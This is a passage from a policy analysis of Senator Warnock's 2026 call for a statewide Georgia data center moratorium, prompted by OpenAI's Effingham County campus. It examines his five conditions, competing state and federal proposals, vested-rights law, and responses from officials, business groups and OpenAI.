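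Most of their evidence came from PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C. By their figures, the cost of securing enough power plants to meet peak demand there had risen from $2.2 billion to $16.6 billion. Georgia is not part of PJM, and the PSC sets Georgia Power's rates, so even a favorable answer from FERC would probably have done little for Georgia households.

*Warnock, Markey Push Trump Admin to Shield Americans*, from Senator Warnock's office, presented the letter as part of his work on the cost of living. He assumed that growth would continue. WGAU's *Warnock seeks protections for ratepayers as data center growth drives energy demand* described his goal as keeping rates affordable while the state attracted new development.

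In January 2026 Warnock secured $50 million in the annual federal funding bill for water and energy projects in areas under pressure from growth, according to his office's *Warnock Secures $50M to Address Growing Energy and Water Demands*. "New economic development projects in Georgia are bringing jobs and exciting opportunities," he said, adding that they strained local resources. The money was meant to help meet demand from new factories as well as data centers. The sum was small for that purpose, one four-hundredth of what OpenAI plans to spend in Effingham alone.

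On July 23, the day after OpenAI announced its campus, Warnock (2026) wrote to EPA head Lee Zeldin about water. He accused the agency of helping data center companies avoid federal scrutiny while leaving small communities to negotiate alone. He wanted the EPA to publish advice for those communities on reducing data centers' water use and protecting water quality.

The letter was harsh in tone, but Warnock's requests were modest. He suggested that the EPA consult developers, among others, and wanted its advice to allow "sustainable, long-term economic development". He cited the 24 local moratoriums as a sign of public skepticism but did not propose one himself. His office's announcement of the letter also mentioned Kemp's veto of the two-year suspension of the sales tax exemption, an early sign that Warnock was looking at state policy as well.

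Warnock had asked the EPA for a briefing within four weeks, or by about August 20, but federal officials had not answered by August 28. He was joining a campaign that others had started. Effingham residents had already organized, Savannah had adopted its pause, and Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democratic nominee for governor, had proposed a moratorium.

### The visit to Effingham County

On the morning of August 28, Warnock viewed the site with John Smith, chairman of the Protect Effingham Alliance, who lives across the street from it. Warnock then went to Zion Lutheran Church in Guyton, about 11 miles away. He met privately with a handful of residents there for about 30 minutes, then spoke to reporters outside.

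The Effingham Herald's *Warnock Criticizes Lack of Transparency on Effingham Data Center* identified five of the residents in a photograph: Raymond Carver, Manjusha Prasad, Carrie Weber, Isaiah Scott and Smith. Senator Warnock's office said the group raised concerns about utility costs and about water, light and noise pollution. Weber told WSB-TV that officials had not given people real information, which "leaves residents scared".

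Smith thanked the Democratic senator for coming to a county that often votes Republican. He said residents expected their representatives to look out for them "even if we didn't necessarily vote for them". Scott, a conservationist, told Jones that he had never seen the community so united, though he thought it unfortunate that a data center was the cause.

Warnock summed up the discussion as "overwhelming, unified concern", which The Current's *Sunday Solutions* (2026) used as a headline. At the press conference he went further and called the residents of Effingham County "united in their concern". The petition and the open house turnout show that opposition was broad and crossed party lines, but "united" is an exaggeration, because some people had gone to the open house to look for work and the local chamber of commerce supported the project. The residents who spoke publicly after meeting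 Warnock were all critics of the project or of how officials had handled it.

The alliance's aims overlapped with Warnock's but were broader. Its media liaison, Evan Karp, told the Effingham Herald that the group wanted "legally enforceable assurances", similar to the guarantees Warnock demanded from developers. But members also described Project Camellia as the last straw after years of overdevelopment, and they hoped to unite residents across the region against it. A data center moratorium would not address the warehouses and subdivisions that had already made the county less quiet.

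### The argument for a halt

Warnock complained mainly that officials had shut residents out. He described the deal as "worked out in the dark, under the cover of night" and asked how a company could bring such a project to a community and "not have a single community hearing". He said people in Effingham "woke up one day and discovered that this was going to happen". No public body had held a hearing on the data center before the development authority's vote.

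Eric Johnson, a member of the authority, had reportedly defended the secrecy by arguing that misinformation would have led the public to reject any data center. Warnock took this to mean that officials did not trust people "to get it right". He called it "the height of arrogance and hubris" to decide without hearing from residents, according to The Current GA. "This is not OpenAI County," he added.

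He also argued that technology companies bring far more money and expertise to contract talks than the communities they deal with. In July he had written that their legal teams "may negotiate dozens of deals at a time", whereas a rural county may never have handled one. His examples suggest that some communities can bargain well and others need help. The utility in Fayetteville had missed a data center's water connection, but Warnock credited the officials who bargained down another company's water request with "the foresight and resources" to do it. This difference is a good reason for the guidance he had requested from the EPA, but a weaker reason to halt construction everywhere.

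Warnock had lost patience with Congress, which could have set federal rules giving every county the same minimum protection. He said that without "common-sense guardrails", "local communities and states find themselves in a race to the bottom".

He had used the same phrase in his letter to the EPA. As an example of such a race, suppose a company would pay $50 million a year in tax in either of two neighboring counties and has no preference between them. If one county offers to halve the bill, the other must match the offer or lose the project. The company still builds in one of the two, but pays $25 million a year. Counties can also compete by promising secrecy or setting looser limits on noise.

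Parts of the Effingham deal fit this account. The authority offered OpenAI half the normal tax, and county commissioner Roger Burdette said officials had not wanted to scare the company away. A statewide rule would stop Georgia counties from undercutting one another on the terms it covered, but other states could still offer better terms. Warnock's reasoning therefore supports a federal rule more strongly than a state one. He presented the Georgia moratorium as a response to Congress's failure to act, which is consistent with his seeing it as second best to a federal rule.

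Warnock concluded that building should stop until developers gave guarantees on utility rates, pollution and transparency. Only then "should they be allowed to build," he said in remarks that Swartz reported. In Effingham, the zoning code let OpenAI build a data center by right. Under Warnock's proposal, a developer would have to meet his conditions first, whatever the local code allowed.

Lawmakers could write guarantees into new standards without pausing construction. The usual reason to pause first is that developers who win approval before new standards take effect may be able to build under the old rules. Warnock's reference to "hundreds" of planned data centers and his complaint that Congress was too slow fit that reasoning.

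Warnock did not oppose data centers in principle, but he wanted people who came to create jobs to also "build relationships with the people who already call this home". He said this was "not theoretical stuff" for him because he was home.

Warnock sounded more hostile in other remarks after the visit. FOX 5 Atlanta quoted him as saying that data centers "raise the price of electricity, the price of water" and "create pollution". This is too strong as a general claim, since some data centers may pay more than they cost to serve. It is also hard to reconcile with his offer to lift the moratorium for data centers that meet his conditions, because none could meet them if every data center raised bills and polluted.

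### The wording of the five conditions

Senator Warnock's office published the conditions as a list on the day of the visit. News accounts of what he told reporters differ from the list on several points.

| Subject | Senator Warnock's office | The Current GA | Swartz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | "There are no water or electric bill increases because of the data center" | No increases for residents | No increases for residents |
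| Taxes | "There are no sweetheart tax giveaways to developers" | Same | Not mentioned |
| Secrecy | "There are no NDAs" | No NDAs for parties to the deal | Developers reject NDAs |
| Air and water | "The data center will not cause air and water pollution" | Developer prevents it | Developer prevents pollution |
| Noise and light | "There is no ambiguity around noise and light pollution" | Developer prevents both | Developer prevents both |

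The largest difference concerns noise and light. The written condition requires clarity, while in both news accounts Warnock demands prevention. A project whose developer openly stated that its fans would be audible at the nearest houses all night could pass the written test but would fail the spoken one. The reporters were paraphrasing and may have merged this condition with the one on air and water. Still, the stricter version would be much more useful to residents worried about a constant hum.

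The tax condition is missing from Swartz's account, from Warnock's own summary of the guarantees he wanted, and from the introduction to the written list, which mentions only utility bills, transparency and pollution. But taxes are one of the few subjects on which local officials have real bargaining power, and OpenAI's tax discount in Effingham is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The written list also describes results, whereas Warnock spoke of guarantees. Before construction, officials can check whether a developer has signed a guarantee, but not whether the data center will raise bills. Taken literally, the list would require someone either to rely on forecasts or to lift the moratorium for a project and find a remedy if the promised results did not follow.

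Warnock's staff wrote that the moratorium could end for a project "only if" it met all five conditions. Read strictly, that does not guarantee that a project meeting them could proceed. The Current GA and most other outlets understood the conditions as sufficient. That is the more natural reading, because a developer would have little reason to offer guarantees that might not be enough.

None of the five conditions requires a public hearing or a local vote, although the lack of these was Warnock's main complaint. Only the ban on NDAs concerns openness, and it would not require officials to tell the public anything. If a project met all five conditions on land where the code allowed data centers by right, residents could still learn of the decision only after it was made. The Effingham Herald's report of the visit described a moratorium lasting until residents had "a meaningful voice" in such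 decisions, which is a fair summary of what Warnock seemed to want, but his conditions would not ensure that residents had one.

*Warnock Calls for Data Center Moratorium After Visiting OpenAI Site*, from Senator Warnock's office, repeated the list the following week. The only change was from "developers" to "data center developers" in the tax condition.

### What he left open

Warnock did not specify who would impose the statewide halt. In theory, the legislature could pass a law, state agencies could withhold permits, or every city and county could act separately. His staff's announcement mentioned no bill and was not addressed to the legislature, the governor or any agency.

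It gave no end date either and, unlike Savannah's ordinance, did not assign anyone to study the subject or propose rules in the meantime.

Warnock also did not say who would decide whether his conditions had been met. They cover electricity rates, water bills, local taxes, contracts, pollution and noise, and no single body in Georgia oversees all of these. Someone would also have to decide which tax deals count as "sweetheart" deals.

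Accounts of the proposal's scope vary. Senator Warnock's office called for a halt to "data center construction", and the follow-up release said "all data center construction". The Current GA likewise described a general moratorium on construction in Georgia. Read literally, such a moratorium would stop work on data centers already under construction, of which Georgia had 35 at the end of 2025. FOX 5 Atlanta referred only to "new data centers", which suggests that those projects could continue.

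Swartz described a still narrower proposal, in which Warnock wanted a moratorium on "similar projects" and his conditions applied "going forward". That could exempt both small data centers and the OpenAI campus itself. Swartz also wrote that the moratorium would apply "unless" companies made certain promises, and CBS News used the same word. This wording could mean that the industry can avoid a halt altogether by agreeing to safeguards, whereas in the written proposal the halt comes first and ends for individual projects.

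WSB-TV, by contrast, reported that the halt would start with the Effingham project, but did not quote Warnock as saying so. In the follow-up release, his staff reproduced the opening lines of 13 news reports, including WSB-TV's and Swartz's, without noting that the two conflict.

The official wording is the better guide, and read literally, it covers Project Camellia. OpenAI does not plan to start construction until early 2027, so a halt to all construction before then would stop the project unless its existing approvals protect it. Warnock had also just visited the site, and it would be odd to base the case for a moratorium on one project and then exempt that project. But the published statement does not demand that OpenAI stop, though he could easily have included that demand.

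Even if the moratorium covered the campus, the ban on NDAs could be read in two ways. If it applies to agreements officials have already signed, OpenAI could never satisfy it. If it applies only to agreements still in force, OpenAI may already have complied when it released the authority's chief executive from his NDA on July 13, nine days before residents learned of the project.

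## What a statewide moratorium would require

Warnock did not say who should impose the moratorium. A state law is the surest route, because the legislature can stop every county and city from issuing permits and can write in exceptions. The governor could act faster but controls fewer of the steps a project needs. Congress could halt construction nationwide, and the Public Service Commission could make power contracts harder to get. Whoever acted would have to deal with developers who already hold approvals and turn Warnock's five conditions into tests that an official could apply.

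### The two House bills of 2026

Ruwa Romman, a Democratic state representative then running for governor, introduced the first moratorium bill, *House Bill 1012*, on January 16. It would have barred counties, cities and other local bodies from issuing any permit, license or certificate for building a data center until March 1, 2027. It exempted permits issued before July 1, 2026, so the halt would effectively have lasted eight months, and developers would have had the spring to get permits.

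The bill created no commission and ordered no study. Romman wanted officials to use the pause to measure water use, energy use and actual revenue instead of relying on projections, according to Axios' *Georgia emerges as a battleground over AI data centers* (2026). Tech Newsday's *U.S. lawmakers push to pause AI data center expansion* (2026) reported that she also argued a delay would give voters a say through that year's PSC elections.

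Derrick Jackson, another House Democrat, proposed a much longer halt. His *House Bill 1059* (Georgia General Assembly, 2026) would have stopped local permits from July 1, 2026, to December 31, 2028, and set up a 14-member commission to study data centers' effects on power, water, health and housing. The governor's three appointees all had to come from the power industry. Legislative leaders would have chosen six members, the PSC's chairperson would have chosen two, and three state agencies would have had one seat each. The bill reserved no seat for residents or local governments.

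The commission's report was due on October 1, 2029, nine months after the halt ended. Unless the commission finished early or lawmakers extended the halt, local officials would have started issuing permits again before the report came out.

Neither bill reached a vote of the full House. Romman's went to the Governmental Affairs Committee and saw no action after January 28, according to Legilist's *HB 1012* (2026). Jackson's reached only a routine second reading on February 2, LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows. They were among roughly 20 proposals that failed that session, Axios' *Data center fight hits Georgia politics* (2026) reported. Supporters must start again in January 2027. Democrats will then control the House and the governor's office, but *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms' first big test* (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) notes that Republicans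 still control the Senate.

Georgia's constitution gives zoning power to counties and cities, so the sponsors of both bills relied on a different clause, which allows statewide limits on land use to protect natural resources, the environment and "vital areas". Both bills defined a data center as any facility built to house working servers, with no minimum size, but limits are easier to justify on those grounds for a campus the size of OpenAI's than for a small server building in an office park.

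Warnock's plan would need a longer bill than either of these. Romman and Jackson offered no exception for projects that met certain standards, so they did not have to write the standards, choose someone to apply them or give rejected developers a way to appeal.

### What a governor could do alone

New York became the first state with a data center moratorium in July 2026, although in April Maine had looked likely to be first. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop processing many incomplete permit applications for data centers that can draw 50 MW or more. She exempted facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*.

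New York's order does not apply to local permits. A project that needs no discretionary state permit may therefore be able to go ahead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The order ties its end to an environmental study and sets no deadline for that study, although news reports often described a one-year pause. A bill in the state legislature would go further, setting a 20 MW threshold and requiring public hearings before future permits, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026).

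To copy Hochul, a Georgia governor would have to work through the state's own environmental permits. OpenAI expects its campus to use too little water to need a state withdrawal permit, and the county would supply that water anyway. The campus's backup generators are more likely to need a state air permit. A freeze on state permits might therefore apply to the campus but not to a smaller data center that needed only local approval.

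It is also doubtful that a Georgia governor could impose a statewide moratorium by executive action alone. Bluestein and colleagues cite an analysis in which the law firm Eversheds Sutherland questioned that authority but thought a temporary or more targeted pause was possible, particularly with the legislature's support. New York's example does not resolve the question, because Davis Wright Tremaine lists the extent of the governor's power as unsettled there too.

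Texas instead acted through its electric grid. In an August 3 letter, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and grid operator to pause approvals until they had audited every data center seeking a connection, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). The Office of the Texas Governor said in *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) that projects failing to comply with the audit will not get a connection.

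Georgia has no comparable grid operator, and its utility commissioners are elected. They could try something similar, but the 2025 rules let their staff object to a large contract only if it fails to protect existing customers. A majority that wanted to refuse all new data centers would probably have to change those rules first. Law360's *Ga. Utility Board Likely To Tighten Rules For Data Centers* reported that the commission's new Democratic majority could treat big users more strictly, though legal limits and the slow pace of energy planning may reduce the effect at first. A PSC moratorium would also not cover data centers that buy power from a cooperative or a city utility, since the PSC does not set those utilities' rates.

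Other governors have chosen narrower measures. Illinois's JB Pritzker halted new sales tax exemptions until lawmakers impose tougher standards, according to Fortune (2026). In Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro ended fast-track permits for data centers, as WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development* reported. In Georgia, an order suspending the tax exemption would be simpler to carry out than a halt to construction, but a company could still challenge the order because the exemption is part of state law.

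### The bill in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill for a national moratorium in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version on June 24. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including projects already under way. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW with the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. OpenAI's campus would be covered.

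The halt would end only when Congress passed further laws and expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release and share the industry's gains with workers. They would also have to ensure that new data centers do not raise utility bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies.

The last three requirements closely resemble Warnock's conditions on bills, pollution and taxes. Sanders's bill would not ban NDAs or limit noise. It would require union jobs and, unlike Warnock's list, let affected communities approve or reject a data center.

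The House bill had nine co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) shows it still in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill also went to the Foreign Affairs Committee because it would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without similar laws.

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won control of the next Congress, but President Donald Trump would probably veto a national pause. The Texas Tribune reported that he criticized Hochul for New York's pause.

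The best argument for federal action is that developers can move data center projects to another state. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, from the policy group AI Now Institute, gives the example of a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affected people who share the same air and water. A Georgia moratorium would prevent moves between Georgia counties, but a company could still build in Alabama or South Carolina.

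### Vested rights and takings

A developer with vested rights can finish a project under the old rules even after the government changes them. In 1986 Georgia's Supreme Court identified four kinds of vested right, according to *Vested Rights, Grandfathering, And Moratoria*, a legal guide. The clearest is the right of an owner with a building permit to build under it despite a later zoning change, even if the owner hasn't spent much money.

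An owner without a permit can sometimes gain the same protection by buying land and spending money while relying on the current zoning and on officials' assurances. The Georgia Court of Appeals accepted such a claim in 2021 from E. Howard Carson, a developer in Forsyth County, north of Atlanta, according to its later opinion in *Carson et al. v. Brown et al* (2023). Carson had discussed a plan for 42 house lots with the county's planning director before buying the land.

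The state Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2022. The planning director could interpret the zoning code but could not promise a building permit on his own, according to Justia's *Georgia Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, so the conversation Carson had relied on did not bind the county.

Once a right has vested, a later law cannot easily remove it. In *Southern States-Bartow County, Inc. v. Riverwood Farm*, the Georgia Supreme Court found a county ordinance unconstitutional as applied to a landfill company, which would have lost its right because it had not started within a year. A state law that canceled vested rights would probably face the same objection, which is a good reason for both 2026 House bills to leave existing permits in place.

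DeKalb County, east of Atlanta, is in a dispute over how far such rights extend. Shadowbox Studios (2026) had a land development permit for a film studio and applied in March to change the use to a data center. The county refused to consider the application because of its moratorium. The company is appealing, arguing that its rights vested before the moratorium began. If it wins, other developers may be able to convert warehouse or studio approvals to data centers during a moratorium.

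OpenAI's signed power contract is of limited help to it. Georgia Power cannot issue or promise a building permit, so the contract can show how much OpenAI has committed in reliance on the zoning, but it is not an assurance from a zoning official. The same is true of the tax deal with the development authority.

By-right zoning helps OpenAI more, because county staff only have to check its plans against the code. But Carson also relied on existing zoning and lost. Without a permit or a binding assurance, OpenAI would have a reasonable claim but could still lose. The residents' lawsuit over the missing zoning hearing could also weaken that claim, because OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the zoning rule if a court struck it down.

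Timing may matter most, because OpenAI plans to start building in early 2027 and the legislature does not convene until January. A law that took effect in July, as House Bill 1059 would have, would probably come after the first permits were issued. It could still affect any later phases of the campus that OpenAI did not yet have permits for, since the campus is due to receive its power in stages from 2028 to 2032.

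A developer without vested rights could still claim the halt was a taking and demand compensation. Even if the land keeps some economic use, courts weigh the owner's loss and reasonable expectations against the nature of the rule.

Temporary halts are easier to defend. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, though it suggested that courts should look harder at pauses of more than a year. Jackson's 30-month halt would have been slightly shorter than the one the court considered. An open-ended halt gives an owner a better argument that the loss is permanent. Savannah described its own pause as "temporary, reasonable, and limited."

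OpenAI's land could still hold warehouses, so a claim that a moratorium had left it worthless would probably fail. A claim for partial loss would be harder to win than one for total loss, but it could be very large, because the company paid $773 million for the site. A developer's $100 million lawsuit led Hill County, Texas, to repeal its moratorium after a month, according to The Texas Tribune.

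### Testing a project against the five conditions

Only the ban on NDAs is nearly specific enough to check as Warnock wrote it. The others need a baseline, a threshold or a definition. For example, a household's electric bill can rise from year to year even if a data center has kept it lower than it would have been. Warnock's phrase "because of the data center" implies a comparison with what the household would have paid without the data center. That amount has to be estimated, and Georgia Power and its critics would disagree about the estimate.

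| Condition | What a law would have to add | Who could certify it |
|---|---|---|
| No rise in water or electric bills | A baseline and the number of years it applies | The PSC for Georgia Power's customers; the local utility for water |
| No sweetheart tax deals | The largest discount allowed, if any | State auditors |
| No NDAs | Whether expired agreements count | The county attorney or state attorney general |
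| No air or water pollution | Limits on emissions and discharges | State environmental officials |
| No ambiguity about noise and light | Limits at neighboring homes and schools | Local zoning staff, with an independent engineer |

To pass a test on bills, a developer could offer a contract that covers all the costs its project adds, along with an independent forecast of rates with and without the project. Project Camellia cannot yet show that it passes, because its power contract is secret and Georgia Power's public promises do not fully cover fuel and construction costs. The project's low projected water use is encouraging, but a certifier would also need to know who pays for the pipes and treatment capacity.

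A PSC certificate might not last as long as the power plants. The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Next Chapter of Data Center Policy in Georgia* notes that future commissioners can soften the commission's rules but not a state law against shifting costs to other customers. But commissioners can also adjust their rules more quickly when forecasts change.

**Taxes.** The evidence would be the tax agreement, compared with the normal bill. OpenAI would pay half the ordinary property tax for 15 years, so it would fail any test that ruled out large discounts. It might pass a test that required only that the county collect more than it did from the empty site. The state sales tax exemption would be harder to judge because every qualifying company can claim it. If half of the $20 billion project consisted of exempt purchases, the exemption would save OpenAI about $750 million. Sanders's wording,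 which forbids any government subsidy, would be much easier to apply.

Sworn statements from the company and local officials, with penalties for lying, would be enough to verify the condition on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). Project Camellia would fail if the condition covers past agreements and might pass if it covers only current ones. Either way, the condition would not make the power contract public.

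**Air and water pollution.** No data center with diesel backup generators could meet this condition literally, because testing the generators pollutes the air. Lawmakers would have to set pollution limits, and perhaps decide whether to count emissions from the gas plants that supply the site. OpenAI's closed cooling loop should reduce wastewater, but a certifier would need emissions figures for the company's generators and a plan to keep battery leaks out of the aquifer.

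A developer could meet the written condition on noise and light by publishing a forecast and accepting fixed limits, such as Statesboro's cap of about 50 decibels at nearby homes. Project Camellia would need an engineer's forecast for the Effingham site, with binding limits and monitoring, rather than officials' impressions of OpenAI's Texas campus.

A local vote would be easier to verify than most of these conditions. Rick Jackson, the Republican nominee for governor, set five conditions of his own, with local support first. *Where they stand* (Bunch, 2026) lists the other four as an analysis of financial benefits, full payment of utility costs, a transparency agreement and strict environmental standards. Jackson's conditions apply to individual projects and would not halt the rest of the industry.

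### A pause for study or a halt with conditions

Romman's bill and Savannah's ordinance both have end dates. A temporary pause is meant to give officials time to learn enough to write good rules without new applications arriving. With a deadline, officials have a reason to finish, developers know when they can apply, and the pause is easier to defend in court. Keisha Lance Bottoms described her own proposed moratorium to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution as an "opportunity to reassess."

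A fixed end date also gives the industry a reason to delay. It could oppose every new rule, wait for the pause to expire and build under the old code. Jackson's commission might have allowed that by reporting nine months late.

Warnock's approach removes this incentive. If the halt lasts until a project meets the conditions, a company gains nothing by waiting and has good reason to offer better terms. Responsible projects would also not have to wait for a general study. The Sierra Club's Georgia chapter took a similar position in October, calling for a statewide halt to new construction until the state adopted certain safeguards (Sierra Club, 2026).

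The exemption works only if a project can realistically qualify for it. If nobody is assigned to certify projects, or if the conditions require zero pollution, the halt becomes a ban that lawmakers never voted for. Sanders's bill carries a similar risk, because it would stay in force indefinitely if Congress deadlocked.

Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by setting an end date and letting projects that meet published standards go ahead sooner. Developers would then have some protection if the state never appointed a certifier. Supporters of Warnock's version would lose some bargaining power as the date approached, though a two-year pause would still be costly for companies racing to build AI data centers.

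## Responses to Warnock's call

Most of the politicians quoted against Warnock's moratorium had rejected the idea before he proposed it. Keisha Lance Bottoms had been calling for a statewide pause since April, and Republicans had responded to her over the summer. Some news reports then presented those responses as replies to Warnock, although his moratorium would let individual projects go ahead.

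### Local choice

Governor Kemp objected mainly that a statewide halt would overrule communities that want data centers. On June 3 he told Bloomberg Television that Bottoms had taken "just an insane position", the Washington Examiner reported. He described visiting Early County, a poor county of 11,000 people in southwest Georgia where a sawmill had just closed. He said people there asked him to help them get a data center as soon as he got out of the car. In late July he told Politico that a "blanket moratorium" was "indeed insane", according to Capitol Beat (2026). On September 1, FOX 5 Atlanta reported Kemp's use of the word "insane" alongside Warnock's proposal.

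Kemp's office took a milder tone after Warnock's call. His deputy press secretary, Annalise Morning, told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Kemp did not support a "blanket, statewide moratorium" and preferred to let communities choose (Buis, 2026, *Data Center Debate Draws Contrast Between Democrats and GOP in Georgia*).

The word "blanket" describes Bottoms's pause better than Warnock's, because Warnock's plan would still allow a data center in Early County if the developer met the five conditions. The tax condition might be the hardest to meet there, because a poor county far from Atlanta may have little to offer a company except a large tax discount.

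Effingham is a counterexample to Kemp's argument, since officials there chose the project before most residents knew of it. Kemp had addressed this complaint in July. He conceded that some data centers had been announced or even started "in the dead of the night", but said OpenAI's was different because the company had met local officials and utilities in advance. Warnock objected to those same private talks, so the two men hardly disagree about what happened. They differ on who counts as "the locals", which can mean local officials when Kemp uses it but means residents for Warnock.

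Kemp could reasonably answer that Effingham's experience supports a law requiring public hearings rather than a halt in every county. Such a law would have helped people in Effingham without delaying anyone in Early County. Places that want no data centers can already refuse them, and about 40 had adopted pauses by late August. But the legislature had just dropped a proposal to restrict NDAs, so residents elsewhere had little reason to expect that protection soon.

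Local choice also works badly when costs cross county lines. Kemp said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia's data center future* (2026) that communities should decide and that the state did not need to be "telling them to do that". Yet he has defended the state sales tax exemption, which was projected to cost nearly $3 billion in 2027, according to the same article. Taxpayers in counties that refuse data centers help pay for it. On electricity, Kemp replied that the PSC's rate structure makes data centers pay for new power plants, but whether it does depends on contract terms and future commissioners.

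### Jobs and tax revenue

On the day of Warnock's visit, the Effingham development authority and the local chamber of commerce thanked him for his concern. "We should be asking the hard questions," they told WSB-TV, but they said the county must not lose sight of the opportunity. Swartz reported that county officials expected lower taxes, less traffic and a more varied economy.

Chris Clark, president of the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, told WSB-TV that not every community should attract a data center but that "for some communities, it's a good fit". He had recently begun recruiting local leaders who wanted a data center. Clark had published a newspaper column titled "Georgia needs data centers to compete" the day before Warnock spoke.

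A reader with more than 40 years in urban planning replied in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Pro-data centers push needed more balance* (2026), accusing Clark of offering catchy phrases instead of facts. The planner pointed out that data centers are private businesses whose profits go to very large technology companies, and wrote that data centers instantly overwhelm local supplies of power and water. That last claim is too sweeping, at least for water, since OpenAI's campus is supposed to use about as much as 100 homes.

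*Georgia risks competitive advantage with bills that curb data center growth* (2026), a March opinion column in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution supporting the industry, put data centers' contribution to the state's economy in 2023 at $25.7 billion. It credited them with $1.06 billion in state taxes and $767 million in local taxes. Those totals come from existing data centers, which a halt to construction would not close. A halt would put future growth at risk, but the totals do not show how much.

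Justice and Shepherd's study for the state auditor partly supports Warnock's opponents. If most data centers would have come without the sales tax exemption, Georgia could end the exemption and still keep most of them, whereas a moratorium would also stop projects that needed no subsidy. The state's losses would depend on how many developers waited or met the conditions, and how many built in another state.

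LaGrange, a city southwest of Atlanta, had adopted a moratorium by April, according to Axios, and Google announced a billion-dollar expansion there on July 22, the same day as OpenAI's announcement. This suggests that pauses do not always drive companies away, but the evidence is limited because Google was already in the city and the pause may not have applied to its expansion.

President Trump had made an economic case for data centers in July, the month before Warnock's call, according to Legis1. He wrote on Truth Social that communities that accepted them would be "successful and rich" and those that refused would end up "backwards and poor". In the same post, he called the industry the "Golden Goose".

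Trump's warning is most plausible for a place like Early County, which has few other offers. Even there, a data center could bring few jobs, since in a county that small it can qualify for the sales tax exemption by creating five jobs. Effingham was already growing quickly, and some of the campus's opponents wanted less development of any kind, so a promise of faster growth would not persuade them. The payments the county expects from OpenAI are a better argument there.

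### Competition with China

Representative Mike Collins, the Republican running against Senator Jon Ossoff, told reporters in early August that the United States was in an AI race with China. He was at the Georgia Chamber's annual luncheon in Athens, which drew more than 1,000 people, according to The Current (2026). Governor Brian Kemp told business leaders in Gwinnett County the same month, "This is a race we cannot afford to lose." He had told Politico that some of AI's implications for defense and cybersecurity were "very scary", but that he was more worried that China would win and use the technology against the United States.

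Georgia is a large enough market for a halt there to matter. Bunch reported that metro Atlanta had more data center space under construction in the first half of 2026 than any other part of the country. Pauses in other states weaken the usual reply that a company delayed in Georgia can build in Alabama or Ohio and keep the computing power in the United States. New York and Texas had both adopted pauses by August, and a company cannot quickly replace a site with 3.2 GW of power.

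A better reply is that Warnock's conditions mostly concern who pays for data centers and who is told about them. If finishing a data center early is worth as much as Kemp and Collins believe, its owner can afford to cover its power costs and accept limits on noise. This assumes the state has someone ready to certify the project, and Warnock did not arrange for that.

Both Republicans also insisted that the decision should be local. Collins said data centers "are local issues". This position is hard to reconcile with the argument about China, because a county commission deciding a rezoning has little reason to consider national security. If the race with China were important enough to rule out a statewide pause, it would also be a reason to oppose the 40 or so local pauses, which neither man proposed to overturn.

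### What comes after a pause

Katie Frost, a Republican strategist, made a more practical objection. She told Buis that a moratorium is an easy way for politicians to get ahead of the issue, but that it "doesn't actually address the problem" unless a new policy is ready when it ends. She was referring to a one-year pause. Her criticism applies well to House Bill 1012, which ordered no study and set no standards, but less well to Warnock's proposal, which has no end date and outlines a policy, though someone else would have to turn its five conditions into rules.

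Supporters of a moratorium can reply that lawmakers passed no new rules in 2026 without one, and that a halt in construction would give developers more reason to help lawmakers agree on rules. Nobody has tested this in Georgia, where lawmakers never seriously considered a moratorium, according to Newsday.

Josh Tolbert, a candidate for the Public Service Commission, wanted the commission to address the problem instead. He told Buis that bills in the legislature and companies' pledges to protect ratepayers would not "comprehensively solve the problem", and that the commission had to keep indirect costs off customers' bills. He was right that the commission has that power, but it could do nothing about secret tax negotiations or the noise from cooling fans.

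J. Thomas Perdue of the Georgia Public Policy Foundation, a think tank, called data centers necessary but said they had to be open about their effects on a community. He also urged people not to "fall for common misconceptions". Bottoms had also said at the luncheon in Athens that Georgians needed to "separate fact from fiction", and she concluded that the state should stop building until it had better information.

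### OpenAI's reply and the defense of secrecy

OpenAI avoided arguing directly with Warnock. "We support Senator Warnock's focus on protecting Georgia families and local communities," the company said in a statement to Swartz. A spokesperson then repeated the company's July promises on electricity costs, closed-loop cooling and community benefits.

In the remarks Swartz published, OpenAI endorsed Warnock's aims but did not say whether it supported or opposed a moratorium. Its promises cover electricity costs and water use, but not the tax discounts, NDAs, or noise, light and air pollution that he also listed.

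Air pollution was already a concern. Beth Remmes of Georgia Interfaith Power & Light had gone to the July open house, where company representatives told her that diesel generators would back up only a small part of the system. "What is a small part of a $20 billion system?" she asked in an interview with Capitol Beat, and she wanted the answer in writing.

The spokesperson said OpenAI had been meeting residents and local groups since it announced the project, but Warnock's complaint was about the nine months before the announcement.

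Brandt Herndon, the development authority's chief executive, defended the secrecy of those months as necessary to compete for projects. He also told Swartz that the deal involved "privately controlled property", although the authority owned the land and had chosen to let a private company develop it.

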